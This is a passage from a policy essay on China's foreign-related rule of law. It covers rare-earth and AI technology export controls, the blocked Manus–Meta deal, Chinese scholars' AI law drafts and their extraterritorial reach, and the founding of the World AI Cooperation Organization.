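In May 2026 Wingtech claimed 8 billion yuan under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The minister's order might count as a discriminatory restriction under Article 12. The court's decision is harder to classify that way, because it arose from a dispute over how the chief executive had run the company.

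Qiao-Franco and colleagues say poor diplomatic preparation and follow-up probably made a containable conflict worse. The Dutch government had legal control over the headquarters, but China could stop the product, which mattered more in the short run.

### Models, algorithms and engineers

China can stop a shipment of magnets at a port, but AI technology is harder to control because a company can send a model abroad as a file or move the people who know how to build it.

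刘, 蒋 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 企业出海（三）*, a briefing by the law firm Han Kun, describe two overlapping systems. The Export Control Law covers dual-use technology. The older rules on technology trade rely on a catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, and a company needs a licence from its provincial commerce department to send restricted technology abroad. The lawyers list three restricted entries that bear on AI:

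- personalised recommendation based on data analysis, which China added in August 2020 while Trump was trying to force a sale of TikTok;
- networking and parallel processing for supercomputers that perform at least 97 trillion operations a second;
- software for such supercomputers and for parallel computing.

None of these entries names language models. The supercomputer threshold also looks dated, since a single Nvidia H100 exceeds it at the low precision used for AI training. Whether the catalogue covers a given model therefore depends heavily on how officials interpret the entries.

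In the lawyers' experience, officials increasingly ask whether a technical capability has in substance moved abroad, and care less about whether anyone handed over source code. They say an AI company may be exporting technology if it relocates its whole research team and the foreign entity then uses algorithms and training methods developed in China. The same may be true if the company licenses model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to a foreign company, puts them on a foreign server where others can access them, or is acquired by a foreign buyer. The lawyers are advising cautious clients, and they cite no penalty or court decision. Their reading is also hard to reconcile with the fact that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba regularly publish model weights for anyone to download.

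Decree 837, the State Council's 2026 regulations on outbound investment, addresses the same problem by regulating companies. According to Pieke and colleagues, it gives the authorities wide control over Chinese businesses' foreign operations and their transfers of staff, technology and data. The authorities can unwind an overseas deal after it has closed. Pieke and colleagues expect the decree to end Singapore's role as a haven for Chinese companies.

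Manus had taken that route. Its Chinese founders built a popular AI agent, moved the company to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell it to Meta. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on export control, technology exports and outbound investment. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it. It used a different power, the security review of foreign investment in China. The decision will deter other founders, but it did not settle whether moving engineers and code to Singapore counted as a technology export.

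### Did the law win the truce?

Wilhelm makes the boldest claim for these laws. The trade war of 2018–2019 ended with higher tariffs on both sides and a purchase agreement that later collapsed, but in 2025 China got a truce. Wilhelm argues that the foreign-related rule of law made the difference by giving China "an export control scalpel" alongside its "tariff hammer".

The comparison has some merit, because China already dominated rare-earth refining in 2019, so its control of supply can't by itself explain why the second trade war went differently. But the Commerce Ministry published a draft of the Export Control Law in June 2017, well before Xi named the doctrine, so the doctrine did not produce the idea for the law, though it may have sped up the law and its later regulations.

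In 2010, China apparently cut off mineral exports without a statute. Rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped during a dispute over a detained fishing captain, but Chinese officials denied any embargo, and a government can't easily bargain with an embargo it denies. Published rules seem to have helped in 2025 mainly by letting China bargain with its controls. It could suspend a control until a fixed date, exchange the suspension for a concession on the 50% rule, and then extend it by two months to keep the talks going.

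Rao argues that the law should also be taken seriously because a legal threat is more credible than a speech. Passing and administering a statute takes effort and resources, and the public then expects the government to act on it. Using the law is also less burdensome for China than improvising retaliation, as it did when it shut the South Korean retailer Lotte's Chinese supermarkets in a dispute over a missile-defence system. Rao calls this use of law "lawfare" and does not use the Chinese doctrine's name.

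Both arguments depend on China's control of the minerals. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of refining above 90%. China's early sanctions on American defence companies also had a sound legal form, but as Rao notes, the companies did little business in China, and Washington did not offer a truce to get the sanctions lifted.

Trade figures from the truce also suggest that the simpler April licensing rules accounted for much of the restriction on exports. American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals from China fell by almost 75% in the 11 months after the deal, from 76.8 to 19.3 tonnes a month, according to Yam News, a Taiwanese site that summarised foreign reports. The October controls were suspended throughout that period, while the April licensing continued. This evidence is only suggestive, because the figures don't separate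 the effect of refused licences from that of buyers stockpiling earlier or finding other suppliers.

The later extensions also had other causes. When the State Council's tariff commission extended China's tariff suspension in November 2026, it noted that American courts had struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers. The rulings weakened Washington's position but came too late to explain the original truce. If the laws were meant to deter new American restrictions, they did not prevent the remote-access rule. Most of China's leverage came from its refineries, though Wilhelm is right that law made it easier to use.

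### Do China's controls pass a Chinese test?

A year before the October controls, Ma Mingjun of Sun Yat-sen University published *反思出口管制法域外适用* (2024), one of the more careful Chinese arguments against such rules. Ma belongs to the university's institute for foreign-related rule of law, but bases the paper's argument on international law and does not use that phrase in it.

Ma would limit the freedom that Liao found in the *Lotus* judgment to purely domestic matters. A state that regulates conduct in another country must show a recognised basis for doing so and a genuine link to the conduct.

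How much the exporting state must show depends on the transaction. Few governments object when a state bars its original customer from reselling a controlled item or changing how it is used. If an unrelated foreign company resells the item to a blacklisted buyer or an embargoed country, the exporting state can cite national security, but Ma would require it to produce at least preliminary evidence of the threat. For resale to anyone else, Ma borrows a standard from competition law, under which the effect on the exporting state must be either substantial, or direct, significant and reasonably foreseeable.

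Ma objects most strongly to rules that let a country control exports of foreign goods merely because they contain its materials or were made with its technology. Ma argues that international law does not give goods a nationality, and that the practice of one much-criticised state cannot create a new custom. If every government claimed control over such goods, a chip containing technology from a dozen suppliers might need licences from several governments. In 2024, Ma described these rules as peculiar to the United States.

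Announcement No. 61 fails this test because its 0.1% threshold and its technology rule both depend on the origin of an input, which Ma rejects as a basis for jurisdiction. A dollar's worth of dysprosium in a Japanese magnet is also unlikely to have a substantial effect on China.

The Chinese government could call the controls a countermeasure, which Ma accepts can excuse an otherwise unlawful act. A countermeasure must respond to another state's breach of international law, be proportionate, and aim to end the breach rather than punish it. Even if the American 50% rule was such a breach, the announcement also applied to manufacturers in Japan and Germany, which had not committed it. The WTO's security exception would not help much either. Ma reads recent rulings to mean that ordinary technological competition is not an "emergency in international relations".

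Other Chinese rules are easier to defend. Article 44 of the Export Control Law, as Ma describes it, applies to foreigners only if their violation endangers China's national security and interests and hinders its non-proliferation obligations. The 2024 notice on gallium covers Chinese-origin material resold to a country that China has barred from buying it, so China could justify the notice on national security grounds if the ministry produced evidence. China could defend refusing licences for foreign military users in a similar way. If the ministry lets the pause on Announcement No. 61 lapse on 10 January, Japanese and European manufacturers will be able to cite a Chinese scholar when they object to the announcement.

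## AI law drafts and the effort to shape international AI rules

Foreign manufacturers accept China's export controls because they need Chinese minerals. China has less leverage over international AI rules, which depend on other governments' consent. Many Chinese legal scholars write about how to win that consent, but few mention the foreign-related rule of law by name. *International Practices and China's Reflections on Soft Law Governance* (2026) is typical. It recommends a mix of binding and non-binding rules at home and a larger Chinese role in international governance, but the doctrine's name does not appear in its abstract.

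The main exception is a 2025 article from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动*, in which Shen Wei and Chenxu Anli argue that China should use "foreign-related rule of law" (涉外法治) to turn its domestic AI rules into international ones. The article came out of a state-funded research project on American sanctions against China.

### How Chinese rules might spill over

Shen and Chenxu start from the premise that international AI law is weak. No worldwide treaty governs AI, and customary law, which grows out of what states do over long periods, can't keep up with the technology. Most existing rules are soft law, meaning declarations, guidelines and other non-binding texts. Some trade agreements have an article on AI, but the parties promise little more than their best efforts.

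In the meantime, international AI rules draw on national and regional laws. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. That year the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened an AI treaty for signature that takes a similar approach to risk. Shen and Chenxu regard the treaty as the EU's domestic model carried into international law, and they want China to do the same with its own model. They also want China to act early. They argue that a government with complete, effective rules of its own has an easier time in negotiations, because a treaty modelled on those rules will require few unpopular changes at home.

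Shen and Chenxu see speed as what China has to offer. China regulates AI one use at a time, with separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The 2023 generative AI rules took about three months to go from public consultation to publication. Shen and Chenxu concede that the result is less systematic than the EU's law.

China could influence AI rules abroad in one way through the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which encourages members to base their product regulations on international standards. If an international standards body adopted a Chinese method for testing the software in delivery robots, for example, other governments might write that method into their own binding regulations without negotiating an AI treaty. This approach is limited because the agreement covers goods, while most AI reaches foreign users as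 an online service. Shen and Chenxu also describe a "diffusion first" strategy, in which Chinese AI technology enters developing economies before detailed international rules exist.

Shen and Chenxu's evidence that spillover is already happening is weak. Their main example is the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that China published in October 2023. They note that China followed it with a UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024 with more than 140 co-sponsors. They also find the Initiative's ideas in the UN's Global Digital Compact. But the Initiative is a diplomatic statement, not a law, and Shen and Chenxu acknowledge that China has yet to write its principles into specific domestic legislation. The resemblance to the Compact also does not show where the Compact's ideas came from, since almost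 every government endorses inclusion and development.

China will also find it hard to export the speed of its AI rulemaking. Its ministries can issue rules quickly because they don't have to wait for the legislature, and a treaty can't reproduce that.

Chinese technology has spread more visibly than Chinese law. Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a Fudan University report, that China and the United States both try to settle their testing systems and compliance templates at home and then draw other countries in. They describe Skyvast Cloud, a Malaysian company that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. Malaysia's national AI platform also adapts models from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Yet Malaysia presents its system as "sovereign", with control over data at its centre, and has not adopted Chinese law along with the models.

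### Shen's criticism of the European treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on AI. Shen and Chenxu call it a "weak treaty", or a slightly upgraded declaration. Many of its obligations use words such as "encourage" and "as appropriate", and parties can often satisfy them by following their existing national law. The convention had not come into force when they wrote.

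Shen Wei examined the treaty at greater length with another doctoral student, Wu Bingxuan, in *人工智能治理需要什么样的国际条约?* (2025). They credit it with turning principles from dozens of declarations, including transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, into treaty articles. They also note that Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay joined the negotiations from outside the Council of Europe. Still, they conclude that it falls short of an ideal AI treaty in its form, drafting and number of participating countries. When they wrote, it had 11 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. China is neither a member nor an observer of the Council.

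Shen and Wu also suspect that the treaty has a strategic purpose. They think it strengthens the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies and governments elsewhere to adopt EU rules because the European market is too big to give up.

Two of these complaints conflict, because loose wording probably helped to get the United States to sign, and a stricter treaty would have had even fewer signatories. A Chinese-led treaty would face the same choice between stricter terms and more signatories.

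Shen and Wu advise China to keep developing soft law, such as its own international initiatives, while helping to draft binding treaties. Shen and Chenxu call soft law a "ferryman" because governments first agree on non-binding principles and later turn some of them into obligations. The Council of Europe's treaty is a fair example of this method, although Shen and Chenxu consider the result weak.

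### Ma Xinmin's four contests

The Foreign Ministry's legal adviser, Ma Xinmin, was more neutral about the European treaty, saying only that the draft might become the first international convention on AI. In the same 2024 speech to the Chinese Society of International Law, Ma treated the UN Charter as the basis for AI governance and gave important roles to humanitarian and human rights law. Geopolitechs' *Legal adviser of China's foreign ministry* prints excerpts of the speech in Chinese and English, and the doctrine's name does not appear in those excerpts.

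Ma then listed four disagreements in global AI governance:

- who leads it;
- which ideas about regulation should prevail;
- how to reconcile data sovereignty with data sharing;
- how to reconcile AI development, national security and human rights.

Geopolitechs translates all four as "battles", and its headline adds that they are between "the West and the East". Geopolitechs also suggests that the list reflects a traditional Chinese "battle mindset".

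The original Chinese is milder. Ma's word, 争, can mean a contest, a dispute or a difference of opinion, as in 理念之争, a disagreement about ideas. Xi's speeches use a different word, 斗争 ("struggle"). More importantly, Ma said that global governance needs to handle these contests "in a balanced way" (平衡处理), which fits poorly with the idea of a battle to be won. The quoted passage also does not mention East or West.

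Geopolitechs has a point about the first item, "dominance" (主导权), however. Countries can compromise between data sovereignty and data sharing, but by definition only one side can have dominance. By including it, Ma accepted that somebody will lead. The newsletter also criticizes both governments and urges them to drop the battle mindset before their first official talks on AI.

### A Chinese AI law that reaches abroad

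China has moved slowly towards a general AI law. *人工智能立法* (Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, 2024) traces the early history. In June 2023 the State Council planned to send a draft to the legislature. The legislature's own five-year plan, published that September, did not mention one, but the State Council listed the draft again in May 2024. It then dropped the draft from its 2025 plan and promised only to advance legislation on the healthy development of AI. In July 2026 Yao and colleagues still described China's AI regulation as a collection of ministry rules and standards for particular uses, and wrote that both China and the United States wanted to avoid legislating too early. However, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI.

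The best evidence of what effect a Chinese AI law might have abroad therefore comes from scholars' drafts, which have no official standing. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Two of its articles are in line with the doctrine's aims, though they don't name it. Article 11 commits the state to take part in making international AI rules and standards, and to promote mutual recognition of them between countries. Article 2 applies the law to AI work outside China that affects, or "may affect", China's national security, its public interests, or the lawful rights of Chinese individuals and organisations.

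Article 2 is very broad. If a Brazilian company builds a hiring system in São Paulo for Brazilian employers and the system rejects a Chinese citizen, it has arguably affected that person's rights, so Chinese law would apply.

Under Articles 23 to 25, a developer needs a permit for any product on a "negative list" of sensitive AI, and only a company established in China and run by a Chinese citizen can get one. Read literally with Article 2, these articles would require some foreign laboratories to get a permit they could not qualify for. The drafters presumably did not intend this, and a regulator would probably read the articles more narrowly.

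Xu and Zhang want the real law to have similar reach. They complain that China's existing AI rules apply only within its borders, which lets foreign companies escape them and weakens China's discourse power. Their complaint is somewhat overstated, because the 2023 rules on generative AI already let the authorities block foreign services that break them. A clause like Article 2 would mainly add power over foreign AI that has no users in China.

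They also propose a "blocking mechanism", through which the AI law would declare that China does not accept other countries' long-arm interference in its sovereignty. China has a model for retaliation in Article 26 of the Data Security Law of 2021, which allows it to answer discriminatory foreign restrictions on trade or investment in data technology with equivalent measures.

### Is it only long-arm jurisdiction when others do it?

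A few pages before making these proposals, Xu and Zhang attack the EU's AI Act for its own "long-arm jurisdiction". They say its approach is to regulate anything it touches, which looks protectionist and weakens multilateral cooperation. Shen and Chenxu similarly warn that states may breach international law by extending their AI laws too far abroad, and then recommend that China export its rules.

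Pieke and colleagues point out that the Chinese government's Decree 835 targets other states' improper extraterritorial jurisdiction while also asserting China's right to regulate conduct abroad that has a connection to China.

The Chinese answer is that extraterritorial law is acceptable and only its abuse is wrong, much as Liao argued about American sanctions. Xu and Zhang want the AI law to define abuse. They justify China's own extraterritorial rules by familiar principles of jurisdiction, which let a state regulate its territory, its nationals and threats to its vital interests. Shen and Chenxu would instead export Chinese rules through treaties and standards. Their proposal is much easier to defend than a clause like Article 2 because other governments are free to reject those treaties and standards.

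The distinction between use and abuse is sound, but it does not support the Chinese drafts. The EU's law applies to a foreign company if it puts an AI system on the European market or if people use the system's output in the EU. It would not cover the Brazilian hiring system just because a French citizen had applied for a job in São Paulo. The European law would fare much better under the effects test that Ma Mingjun proposed for export controls than a law triggered by anything that "may affect" a Chinese person.

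China's own diplomacy also supports the European position. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* calls on those who supply AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and strictly obey their laws. The Chinese text adds that suppliers should "accept the legal jurisdiction of other countries" (接受他国法律管辖), a phrase the English version omits. A company can obey a foreign law voluntarily, but accepting jurisdiction means answering to foreign regulators and courts.

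Under that principle, a Chinese developer with European users should answer to European authorities. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority restricted DeepSeek after the company said European law did not apply to it. Italy could have quoted the Initiative's phrase in response, although the Initiative is not legally binding.

Other passages are fairly clearly aimed at Washington. In them, China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and it opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. China's own rare-earth rules of October 2025, now suspended, are hard to reconcile with this position.

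### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The Initiative ends by supporting talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, but the body China went on to create is outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed this body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai in July 2025 and published a 13-point action plan with it. Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

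*Why China's AI initiative is critically important* (2025), a China Daily article republished by CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, predicted that the new body would set technical standards and certification rules that Western companies would have to meet. It also asked whether the body would "remain primarily symbolic".

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, with a few in Europe, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing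 from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam were probably among the eight, as they signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists its objectives as wider cooperation, better access to AI technology and services, and safe, ethical AI. None of these objectives includes the power to write binding standards, certify models or punish anyone. SESEC found that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance after the ceremony.

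WAICO's independence from the UN is awkward for China. Yao and colleagues report that the BRICS countries, a group that includes China, Russia, India and Brazil, adopted a declaration that puts the UN at the centre of AI governance and opposes fragmentation and duplication. The UN now has its own 40-member scientific panel on AI and held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, the same month as the signing in Shanghai. WAICO could avoid duplicating the UN's work if it concentrates on giving poorer countries computing power, training and models. If it starts writing rules, as the China Daily commentator hoped, it will clearly overlap with the UN.

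### Has China built a lasting institution?

Huang Jin, the president of the Chinese Society of International Law, argued in a May 2026 article that China should break Western hegemony over the international legal order, help set the agenda for new international laws and gain more power to interpret existing ones, according to a summary by Pieke and colleagues. Huang imagines a unified system of legislation, enforcement, courts, compliance and legal services. This is close to the list that the party drew up for the foreign-related rule of law in 2024, so China would in effect be offering the world the structure of its own legal programme.

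Drawing on a recent study of Chinese "lawfare", Pieke and colleagues find China's strategy more forward-looking in technology than in trade or maritime security, because the rules for technology are still forming. But they conclude that China has not yet built firm, universally shared legal institutions in that field.

WAICO weakens that judgement a little. A year earlier it was only a Chinese proposal, and it is now a treaty-based organisation with at least 37 members, more than three times as many countries and organisations as had signed the European convention by early 2025. But the comparison makes WAICO look stronger than it is, because joining a cooperation body is easier than accepting human rights obligations. Its members make up about a fifth of the UN's membership and don't include the United States, the leading AI power. WAICO also has yet to settle its own governance, so it can't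 be called firmly established.

Yao and colleagues, who are sympathetic to China's aims, think a uniform and demanding set of global rules is unachievable in the short term. They advise governments to lower their expectations and begin with disinformation, cyberattacks and the misuse of models.
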